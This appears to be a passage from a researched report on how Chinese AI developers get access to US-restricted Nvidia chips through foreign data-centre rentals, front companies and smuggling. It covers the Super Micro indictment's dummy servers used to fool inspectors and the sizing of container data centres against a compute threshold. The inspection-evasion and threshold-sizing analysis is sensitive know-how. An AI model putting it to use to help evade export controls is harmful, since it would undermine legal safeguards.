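In November 2025, the Journal traced a similar-sized deal in Indonesia. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, summarises its findings. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 GB200 server racks from Aivres, the Californian company that also supplied Megaspeed. Each rack contains 72 Blackwell chips, so Indosat got 2,304 chips for about $100 million. Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024, and the racks were at Indosat's site in Jakarta by October 2025.

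Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. University representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations, but INF signed the contract. It planned to train financial models and do scientific work such as drug discovery.

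The racks are in Jakarta, and Indosat says INF never gets physical access to them. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* wrongly reported that the racks themselves had gone to China, which would have been diversion.

Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal as long as INF did no work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, which is the narrow reading of BIS's policy statement. INF said that it does no research with military uses and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers go through the same checks, and Nvidia said that its compliance team vets partners before they receive its products. But vetting a buyer beforehand cannot establish what INF trains on the chips after delivery, which is what the lawyers' condition concerns.

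The cluster was also too small for the closer review BIS recommends. Even if each chip used three times the H100's 700 watts, all 2,304 would draw less than 5 megawatts.

Nvidia continued to work with Indosat after the story came out. Fortune (2026) reported in August that both companies were backing Zankore, an AI computing platform in Indonesia led by the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo. Zankore aims to contract 1 gigawatt, hundreds of times the power the Jakarta racks need.

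### How Aivres could keep selling

Aivres began as the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in March 2023. Asia Times traced its history through filings by Inspur's Shenzhen-listed unit, Inspur Electronic Information Industry. An earlier filing called the unit's American business Inspur Systems, but in August 2023 the unit reported a wholly owned American subsidiary named Aivres Systems. Its next annual report did not mention Aivres. By November 2025, according to the Journal, Inspur's stake had fallen to about a third, held through Aivres's parent company.

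Aivres does not disclose who owns the rest. Some Chinese commentators claim that China Greatwall Technology, a state-owned company, now controls all of it, but they cite no official announcement. Eastern Mirror reports that a New York Times investigation in September 2026 found that Aivres had kept the same offices and staff after the name change and continued to serve Inspur's global business.

These links did not bar Aivres from selling Nvidia servers, because the Entity List restricts exports to the particular companies it names. BIS had listed Inspur Group, and according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*, suppliers were unsure at the time whether they also had to stop selling to its subsidiaries. Two years later, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added six of those subsidiaries for helping to develop supercomputers for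 military use. The six included the Shenzhen-listed unit that had once owned Aivres, but not Aivres itself.

Nvidia's sales to Aivres also took place within the United States, so they were not exports and needed no export licence. The headquarters test would not have covered them either, because it applies only to destinations outside the country. If Aivres has a Chinese ultimate parent, it would need a licence to receive the chips in Singapore but not in California. When Aivres shipped servers to Jakarta, the test applied to the buyer, Indosat, and the Journal's lawyers saw no obstacle to the sale.

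The 2025 subsidiary rule, which BIS soon suspended, might not have applied to Aivres either. Inspur's one-third stake is below the rule's 50% threshold, but the rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners, so whether Aivres met the threshold would depend on who holds the rest. Cleary Gottlieb also describes the rule as covering foreign affiliates, and Aivres is American.

US law forbids any company to buy restricted goods on behalf of a listed one, so Aivres would be in a different legal position if it had acted for Inspur. The shared offices and staff are a reason to investigate whether it did, but they do not show that Inspur ordered or paid for any particular shipment. Four officials told the Times that the government had begun looking into Aivres's business and that the status of the inquiry was unclear.

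### Aolani and ByteDance

ByteDance's deal in Malaysia is about 16 times the size of INF's. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), the Malaysian cloud company Aolani is to install about 36,000 B200s for ByteDance to use, in 500 systems of 72 chips each. The build-out is worth more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani had previously run about $100 million worth of hardware. Nvidia said that it had no objection and that the deal was consistent with US export controls.

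Aolani was therefore expanding about 25-fold to serve one customer. It probably would not have ordered these chips without ByteDance, just as Indosat waited for INF. The 36,000 chips would draw 25 megawatts at the H100's 700 watts each, and Blackwells need more. This puts the cluster well above the size at which BIS advises sellers to look more closely. Nvidia evidently knew who the user would be and still approved.

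ByteDance rented chips in Malaysia but still sought to buy chips for use in China. It reportedly planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could get them into the country.

### Datasection and Tencent

Datasection, a Tokyo company, moved from marketing services into AI data centres in 2024. Benzinga (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that it owns B200 chips in a data centre near Osaka and rents the computing power to Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat. ServerNews gives details of the contracts from the same investigation. In July 2025 Datasection signed a $406 million contract with a customer it described only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s, which arrived in August. A second contract, worth $800 million, was for a data centre in Sydney with tens of thousands of B300s, a newer Blackwell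 chip. The first 10,000 B300s were to cost $521 million.

The two contracts total $1.2 billion, the figure Wccftech gives for Tencent's rentals. The sources told the Financial Times that the first 15,000 chips are mainly for Tencent.

The Osaka contract would pay for the chips and leave $134 million towards electricity, the building, staff and profit. If it covers all 5,000 chips, Tencent is paying about $3.09 per chip per hour over a three-year term, or $1.85 over five years. ServerNews reports a five-year term with a two-year extension option, while MEXC reports that Datasection's contracts usually run for three years with a two-year extension option.

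Tencent's contract with Datasection goes through NowNaw, a Tokyo company. Datasection says this is meant to protect client data. An intermediary can do that, but it also lets Datasection avoid naming its customer. When asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. Tencent called its use of cloud services transparent and legal. A short seller, who profits if Datasection's shares fall, has questioned the company's links to Tencent and to a Singapore-based investor. Datasection says its projects comply fully with the law.

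| Operator and site | Reported user | Chips | Reported cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indosat, Jakarta | INF Tech | 2,304 | About $100 million | About $43,000 |
| Aolani, Malaysia | ByteDance | About 36,000 | More than $2.5 billion | About $69,000 |
| Datasection, Osaka | Tencent | 5,000 | $272 million | About $54,000 |
| Datasection, Sydney (first stage) | Tencent | 10,000 | $521 million | About $52,000 |

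The figure for Aolani is the value of the whole build-out, so it may include more than servers.

The deals with ByteDance and Tencent are legally less secure than INF's, because BIS's position is that the headquarters test already covered exports to a data centre where one Chinese company has more than half of the computing power. The Financial Times reported that Tencent was the only user of the chips near Osaka, and ByteDance is to use nearly all of Aolani's computing power. On BIS's view, whoever exported those servers may have needed a licence. Whether the same is true of Indosat's servers depends on whether one counts only the 32 racks or all the computing power at its site.

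Ishihara said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved Datasection's use of the chips. A licence from the department would make that use legal, but Nvidia cannot waive the rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, by November 2026 Nvidia was telling data centres to rent no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese companies. That limit would keep an operator just under BIS's threshold.

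### Moonshot and the servers in Thailand

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips. He wrote on X that it had obtained servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

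Acquiring the servers would be more serious than using them remotely, because a company headquartered in Beijing cannot receive GB300s in any country without a US licence. Such a company could probably rent them lawfully from a Thai operator, unless it used most of the data centre or the operator knew of a military purpose. Kratsios's wording leaves it unclear whether the servers Moonshot acquired were the ones in Thailand.

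BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had restated the ban on purchases seven weeks earlier. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some companies wondered whether the test no longer applied either. BIS answered that the test still applied, and that genuine data-centre operators could continue to use chips they already had until further notice. Tom's Hardware reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, blamed the confusion on BIS's decision not to enforce parts of the controls. Nvidia denied that there had been a loophole and said it had always acted as if there were none.

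Kratsios published little evidence. In the text that news outlets quoted, he did not say how many servers Moonshot had used or when, and he did not name a Thai data centre. He also acknowledged some doubt about what the servers were for by using the word "likely". The government may have more information than it has published, but outsiders cannot check his claim.

His main accusation was that Moonshot had used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, to copy a model made by the American company Anthropic. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions a day earlier over distillation rather than chips.

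The replies also dealt mostly with copying. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless and said China protects intellectual property, according to MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation charge in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Moonshot and Nvidia had not responded to the claim about Thailand when the Taiwanese site Anue published *Kimi K3太強引來調查！白宮控月之暗面違規使用輝達GB300晶片*.

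An official told Schwartz that the US government was investigating how Chinese AI companies get their chips, but that discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

Better evidence that Moonshot used restricted chips came from a different transaction, reported in November 2026. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* relays a Bloomberg report based on documents filed with Beijing regulators. In August, Moonshot had signed contracts valued at 432 million yuan to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips, which would be only 256 chips at eight per server. The price works out to 13.5 million yuan per server, about four and a half times the going rate in the US. That premium would be easier to explain if the servers were in China, where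 buyers cannot get them legally, than in Thailand, but the price alone does not show where they were. Moonshot signed the contracts after it had released K3, so they are not evidence of how it trained that model.

Moonshot has also looked for capacity in Europe. CNBC reported talks with at least one data centre about renting 8,000 or more chips, mainly to run its models for users. BIS's 2025 statement would not cover this use because it is not training.

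### The dispute over the rentals

The operators can point to the wording of the rules. BIS wrote in 2009 that computing capacity is a service, and an Nvidia spokesperson said the export rules allow approved firms to build clouds outside controlled countries "by design". Even supporters of a ban agreed that the law had a gap. Senator Dave McCormick argued for the Remote Access Security Act by saying that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. The operators also say the deals bring benefits at home, and Indosat expects its Jakarta cluster to support AI tools for Indonesia and the region.

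Critics reply that this lawful arrangement gives Chinese developers most of what the controls were supposed to deny them. In the deals with INF and ByteDance, the operator bought chips because a Chinese customer wanted them, and the customer got the computing power without owning the chips. Critics of the INF deal also distrust promises to avoid military work, because Beijing can require Chinese companies to cooperate with the state. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, objected that the government was leaving companies to do their own checks.

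Kendler and others blame the decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule did not itself ban remote use, but Kendler told the Journal that it would have required foreign buyers to accept security conditions, which could have included a bar on Chinese users. Indosat would have needed a licence, since its 2,304 Blackwells exceed the roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents that a buyer could get under the light procedure. Aolani's 36,000 chips would have used up most of Malaysia's cap of about 50,000 even if each counted as only one H100. The rule would have restricted Datasection much less, because Japan and Australia were among the 18 allies that could buy freely.

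The deals undercut the purpose of the controls, as critics say, but Washington can still cut off access to a rented chip more easily than to one in Shanghai. Datasection can cancel its contracts if US rules change, and it expects to find new customers quickly, with perhaps a week's stoppage at worst. The original customer would still keep any model it had already trained, as the engineers in Malaysia did when they took their parameters home.

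Separately from US export controls, a ban on taking private data out of China limits what Chinese technology companies can do with chips rented abroad. If a Chinese client wants a model adapted to its own records, the training has to take place in China.

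## Front companies that buy servers and send them on: the Super Micro and DeepSeek allegations

In the rentals in Jakarta, Osaka and Malaysia, the servers were supposed to stay with the operator while the Chinese customer used them over a network. By contrast, US prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company, supposedly for its own use, and that large numbers of them went on to China. They have charged three people connected with Super Micro, one of whom has pleaded guilty. The Information, a technology news site, has cited anonymous sources in reporting a similar scheme that supplied DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

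### What a delivery address can prove

A genuine Thai buyer could receive H100 servers without a US licence but a Chinese buyer could not, so the legality of a sale depended largely on what the buyer said about where the servers would go and who would use them. Saying they are for a data centre is plausible, since few other businesses need thousands of AI servers. The buyer can sign a certificate that it is the end user and show a lease for a building with enough power. Even if both documents are accurate on the day of the sale, the buyer can still move the servers later.

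Inspections after delivery are meant to deal with this problem. If the machines at the declared address match the sales records, the inspector knows that the servers were there that day. But servers can be moved, so an inspector who finds one in a Thai warehouse in August learns little about where it will be in October.

An inspection can fail because the servers have already been moved and replaced with something else, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, or because the real servers are moved after the inspection, as in the DeepSeek account. Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed have the same limits, even for the chips its staff did see.

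### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes their roles. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Each was charged with conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two carry up to five years each.

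Super Micro is not a defendant, and the indictment refers to it only as a US manufacturer. The company confirmed the same day that the three men were associated with it (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

According to the prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them there. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees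 and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment.

According to the Justice Department, Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that figure as the value of the smuggled goods, but the only amount that prosecutors specifically say reached China is at least $510 million worth of servers, diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors have not put a figure on the rest, but they clearly believe there was more, since they write of "massive quantities" and an FBI official speaks of billions of dollars' worth sold to Chinese buyers.

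Neither sum is easy to convert into a number of chips, because prices differ by model. The $510 million would buy about 2,100 servers with H100s or H200s at the $244,000 each that Megaspeed paid, or about 16,700 chips at eight per server. It would buy about 9,400 B200s at the roughly $54,000 per chip that Datasection paid. Another version of the press release, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a second FBI official who said the men diverted "hundreds of servers". That seems low for $510 million, since fewer than a thousand servers would have had to cost more than half a million dollars each on average.

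The dates coincide with the rush to buy ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, when Megaspeed also bought most of its Nvidia processors. A jump in orders that spring is poor evidence of smuggling by itself, because honest buyers had the same reason to hurry.

### The checks that Company-1 passed

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 long before the indictment. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) gives the chronology from the court document. After a rapid rise in sales, Company-1 accounted for nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2024, and it was at one point Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer. In October 2024 the compliance team paused shipments and ordered an audit. It paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. Over the next few weeks, Company-1 allegedly bought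 and passed on about five times as much as it had bought in the entire June 2024 quarter.

Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. According to NonPro Archive's summary of the charges, Chang helped Company-1's executives manage what the auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

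Company-1 would have needed a lot of space and power. At the same two prices, $2.5 billion buys between 46,000 and 82,000 chips. Even at 700 watts each, which is too low for B200s, the chips would have needed at least 32 megawatts, before counting cooling or the rest of the servers. A forger can write any number of megawatts into a lease. Electricity bills would have been harder to fake, because they cover every month and an auditor could have requested them directly from the supplier.

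Another audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports the allegation that one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun photographed and filmed the replicas for the auditor.

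Several days later BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and in December 2025 it did its own inspection. The Justice Department alleges that Sun and another broker changed the labels and serial numbers on some of the same dummies to prepare for that visit, and that surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce Department officer, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

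A replica can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads stickers, but not one who tests whether the machine works. If half the machines in a warehouse are fake and an inspector tests seven at random, the chance of picking only real ones is 0.5 to the power of 7, or less than 1%. If one machine in ten is fake, the inspector has to test 44 to get that chance below 1%. If the warehouse doesn't have enough power to run a server, the inspector can still open the machine and look for the chips. None of these checks would have shown where the servers went, and even a thorough test would not detect diversion if real machines left the following week.

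Checks worked better in another case involving Thailand because they came before the sale, when the seller could still refuse to ship, rather than after the servers had gone. According to the US Department of Justice, a customer ordered servers for a Thai company in October 2023, and 600 of them were to contain chips from a Californian manufacturer. The chip maker tried to verify the end user in Thailand in early 2024 but could not, and the purchase fell through. An order for another 500 servers for a second Thai company also failed, even though the customer had signed a certificate naming that company as the end user. Prosecutors later charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

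### The case since March

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty at first. The court released Liaw on a $5 million bond and set the trial for 2 November 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*.

On 8 October, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts under a deal with prosecutors. Three match the charges announced in March, and the fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun admitted helping to divert the servers and that the court will sentence him in September 2027.

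The plea is the strongest evidence so far that Super Micro servers went to China through a Southeast Asian buyer. It does not establish how many went, and it is not a finding against Liaw, who still denies the charges. Defendants who make plea deals often get lighter sentences, so Liaw's lawyers could attack Sun's credibility if he testified.

Chang's legal status is less clear. The Justice Department called him a fugitive in March. Bloomberg wrote in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin reported in October that he had not appeared in court. Bloomberg's report may be wrong, since defendants normally enter their pleas in court.

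Super Micro presents itself as a victim of the scheme. It put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and later cut ties with all three. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said nobody else at the company was involved, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Its independent directors are working with outside lawyers and consultants on an investigation that also covers the wider compliance programme. The indictment partly supports Super Micro's account because it describes the compliance team as a target of the deception, although one of the alleged deceivers sat on the company's board. Shareholders have sued, accusing Super Micro of hiding how far it depended on illegal sales to China, according to Reuters' *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*.

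### OBON and the alleged link to Alibaba

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Company-1 was OBON Corp., a Bangkok company, and that Alibaba was one of several final customers in China. Its sources were familiar with the matter and spoke anonymously. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. The prosecutors' office and BIS declined to comment.

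Bloomberg's evidence that OBON is Company-1 also includes import records from Big Trade Data, a trade-data firm. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply at about the time Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024. They recovered in 2025, climbed in April and May and later slowed again. The spring peak is weak evidence, since other buyers in the region were also rushing to buy. The October 2024 fall is stronger evidence because Super Micro's pause applied to one particular customer. The records support only the identification, because they show servers arriving in Thailand but not whether any left.

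OBON has not replied. The phone number on its website was disconnected, and nobody answered Bloomberg's email. At its official address, a member of the building's staff confirmed that OBON employees worked there but would not let the reporter in.

The allegation is awkward for Thailand because OBON helped to create Siam AI, the country's national AI cloud company and its first official Nvidia Cloud Partner. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, is a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra and used to run OBON. He told Bloomberg that Siam AI was not involved and that he could not comment on the suspicions because he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI. An OBON press release still described him as OBON's chief executive in May 2024, four months after Siam AI was incorporated, but it also said that Siam AI's cloud had yet to launch.

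Siam AI says it follows US export law and does not share an office with OBON. The lobby directory in OBON's building lists Siam AI as an occupant. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations said OBON had been one of its server suppliers. Genuine sales to Siam AI could explain where some of OBON's imports went, and would make it harder to tell from customs totals how many servers had left the country.

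The evidence about Alibaba is weaker. Bloomberg's sources said that some of the servers went to the company, but did not say how many or where, and no import record or filing has been published to support their account. Alibaba denied having any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and said that it had never used banned Nvidia chips "at our data centers". That wording does not rule out chips that it rents from others abroad, which was generally legal at the time, but the rest of the denial is hard to reconcile with the sources' account.

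### DeepSeek and the dismantled servers

In December 2025, three months before the Super Micro indictment, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, citing six people with knowledge of the matter. According to the report, intermediaries had the servers installed in data centres in countries that could lawfully buy them. After an inspection there, the intermediaries took the servers apart and sent the pieces to China.

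The inspectors in this account saw real servers in a real data centre, and their notes may have been correct. An unannounced second visit a few months later would have been more useful than a more careful first visit.

Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the story and had received no tips about data centres built to deceive it and then dismantled. It called such smuggling far-fetched but said it follows up any tip. The trouble and expense of setting up a data centre just to pass an inspection is one reason to doubt the story, though the hardware costs far more than a few months' rent. At Datasection's price, even 3,000 Blackwells would cost more than $160 million, and Moonshot's contracts suggest that some Chinese customers pay several times the American rate for access to such chips. The Super Micro indictment also weakens Nvidia's objection, because prosecutors allege that people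 staged thousands of fake servers to pass inspections.

Six sources are stronger evidence than one if they learned of the scheme independently, but The Information did not identify them, so readers cannot tell whether they did.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published some technical evidence on DeepSeek's chips in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which training then adjusts. The chip generates these numbers in parallel, and their exact values depend on how many processor cores it has and how the work is divided among them. Traces of the starting values survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs recovered these traces from models with public weights and searched for hardware settings that would reproduce them.

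DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. Earlier DeepSeek models matched the older Hopper chips. The match disappeared when the researchers changed the number of cores, and they confirmed the V4-Flash result on a physical Blackwell chip. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also matched the GB200 or GB300, which fits Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had used GB300s.

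DeepSeek therefore very probably had access to Blackwells when it created these models. That it also trained them on Blackwells is an inference, since a developer could generate the starting values on one machine and train on others. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the researchers also do not claim to know where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. A rented cluster in Malaysia would leave the same traces as a smuggled one in China. The study makes The Information's report more credible on which chips DeepSeek used, but has no bearing on its account of dismantled servers.

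### Court filings, documents and anonymous sources

Criminal charges are stronger evidence than most of the reporting on this trade, because prosecutors have to produce evidence that the accused can challenge. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case cite encrypted messages about how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go. Such messages would show intent, which customs totals cannot show. Apart from Sun's plea, however, the case still consists of one side's accusations.

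US prosecutors announced five chip-diversion cases between August 2025 and March 2026. In the autumn they charged a Californian man with sending another $300 million of AI servers to China. Taiwan also charged nine people in August 2026. The number of cases is a poor guide to how much is getting through, because a rise could reflect either more smuggling or more investigators looking for it.

Business documents can be good evidence that a company obtained banned chips, particularly when the company wrote them for another purpose and had no reason to incriminate itself. According to Bloomberg, the Chinese parent of one Nvidia partner told regulators in Beijing that it had procured Super Micro servers with banned chips. That disclosure is hard to dismiss as a rumour, but it does not show who sold the servers or whether the seller knew.

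CBS News and C4ADS found that a company called RiCloud had agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to a small whisky importer. If each server held eight chips, that would be 2,400 B300s, worth about $125 million at the roughly $52,000 per chip that Datasection was to pay for B300s in Sydney. A whisky importer has no obvious use for them. The importer might have been acting for a hidden customer, or its owners might have hoped to get into the computing business by subletting the machines. The lease agreement does not show which, or whether the servers arrived or anyone moved them to China. Investigators could start by finding out who was going to fund the lease payments.

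## Data centres built in shipping containers: what fits inside and what can be seen

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say one defendant helped produce false leases, because a company that buys thousands of AI servers has to show where it will put them. A modular data centre could replace much of the building such a company would otherwise need. A factory makes it in units, often the size of a shipping container, with racks, power equipment and cooling inside, and the buyer connects the units on site. There appears to be no public case of anyone using modules to avoid the chip controls. But ZTE and Huawei both sell them, and the newest chips fit so much computing power into one rack that even a small site could be useful to a restricted buyer.

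### ZTE's container and its competitors

ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, launched its container for AI data centres on 3 July 2025. A module can take two kinds of cabinet, according to the press release in DC Post MEA's *ZTE Launches Modular Prefabricated AI Data Center Container* (2025). An ordinary cabinet draws 8 kilowatts and needs only air cooling. An AI cabinet draws 40 kilowatts, and liquid-cooled metal plates attached to the chips carry away their heat. Chilled water cools the air for everything else, and partitions keep the hot and cold air apart.

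The word "container" is a little misleading because workers assemble the modules on site, making the result closer to a prefabricated building than to a box that arrives ready to run. The frame has an upper and a lower part and a floor height of 5.75 metres, about as tall as two stacked high-cube shipping containers. ZTE did not say how many cabinets a module holds, so the power of a whole module is unknown.

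Huawei's *Prefabricated All-in-One Data Center FusionDC1000A-40ft* describes a data centre with power, cooling, fire protection, monitoring and cabinets in one standard 40-foot module. Huawei tests the module at the factory and sells it for long-term outdoor use at places such as mines and universities. The American company Vertiv has a similar product, the SmartMod, with two to six cooling units among the racks and condensers outside to get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use it as their example of a data centre of about 100 kilowatts in a 12-metre container in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international AI agreements.

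ZTE's main selling point is speed. The factory can build the modules while contractors prepare the ground, so a project can take as little as seven months, which ZTE says is nearly 40% less than usual. That would make the usual time just under a year, though RCR Wireless gives it as over a year. ZTE was still advertising the 40% saving in March 2026, according to Manila Bulletin's *ZTE goes all in with AI at MWC Barcelona 2026* (2026). These are ZTE's own figures, and the launch announcement did not name a site built in seven months. The saving also applies only to construction, so a buyer who has to wait two years for a grid connection gains little from it.

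### What the site still has to supply

A module needs an external source of electricity. ZTE suggests solar panels as an auxiliary supply, but a cluster that runs day and night needs a grid connection or generators. A diesel generator producing 1 megawatt burns roughly 6,000 litres a day, so the site would need a fuel tanker every few days.

The site also has to get rid of heat. Liquid carries it from the chips to the edge of the module, and chillers, condensers or fans then release it into the outside air or a body of water. ZTE claims a power usage effectiveness as low as 1.15, meaning the whole site draws 1.15 kilowatts for every kilowatt the computers use. It reaches that figure partly through "natural cooling sources", such as cold outside air, and a site in Malaysia or Indonesia would have less of that than one in northern China.

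A slow fibre connection can be enough if the customer can wait for data to transfer, or brings the training data on hard drives as the Chinese engineers in Malaysia did. It is harder to do without staff. ZTE's *Powering the AI Era* (2026) says remote management will reduce the number of people on site, but someone still has to replace failed parts and deal with coolant leaks.

### How many cabinets for 12 million TPP

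The US rule of November 2026 includes a threshold of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), which can be used to estimate how much fits in a container. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so reaching the threshold takes about 758 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 95 would draw up to 969 kilowatts. At ZTE's best efficiency, the whole site would draw up to 1.1 megawatts.

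The buyer needs 24 of ZTE's 40-kilowatt cabinets if each holds four servers. Four servers draw 40.8 kilowatts at full power, slightly above the cabinet's rating, so a cautious engineer would put three in each and need 32 cabinets. Data-centre cabinets are usually about 60 centimetres wide, so 24 of them would take up most of two 40-foot containers, before counting the power and cooling equipment. The servers would cost about $23 million at the $244,000 that Megaspeed paid for each H100 or H200 server.

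The same calculation gives a very different result for Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 chips. Nvidia lists 2,520 quadrillion operations per second at 4 bits, without sparsity. In the formula's units, that is 2,520,000 × 4, or 10.08 million TPP. The result at 8 bits is the same, because the rack does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. One rack therefore reaches 84% of the threshold and counts as 637 H100s. At 16 bits, a format that developers also use for training, it does the work of only about 291 H100s, so "H100-equivalent" overstates the newer chip's performance in some jobs.

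ZTE's 40-kilowatt cabinet could not power or cool this rack. Nvidia's datasheet gives no power figure for the rack, but the company says elsewhere that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips. That works out to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, presumably including cooling and networks, or 180 kilowatts for 72 chips. Nvidia's performance estimates for a smaller Rubin system assume 1,800 watts per chip. At that rate the 72 chips alone would draw about 130 kilowatts, still more than three times what the cabinet supplies. A buyer could not spread the rack over five cabinets, because the 72 chips work as a single machine through switches built into the rack.

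The previous generation would not fit either. NVIDIA lists the GB300 NVL72, the type of rack that turned up in Shanghai, at 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives 4.32 million TPP. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the rack's total power draw at 2.12 kilowatts per chip, or about 153 kilowatts in all.

| Hardware | TPP | H100-equivalents | Power | Power for 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
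| Eight-chip H100 server | 126,656 | 8 | 10.2 kW | About 970 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 4.32 million | 273 | About 153 kW | About 420 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 10.08 million | 637 | About 180 kW | About 210 kW |

The power figures are not exactly comparable, because the H100 server's figure leaves out cooling and the network between servers. Including these would make the newer racks look even more efficient by comparison.

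A buyer with ZTE's module could instead use Rubin chips in Nvidia's eight-chip servers, each with a TPP of 1.12 million. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, a server needs about 20 kilowatts, so two would just fill a cabinet's power allowance. Eleven servers in six cabinets would pass 12 million TPP, which would take 24 cabinets of H100s. The smaller servers lack the fast links among 72 chips, which matter most for the largest models. The same approach works for Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a rack of four eight-chip B300 servers that draws about 56 kilowatts, and two of those servers would fit within ZTE's cabinet limit.

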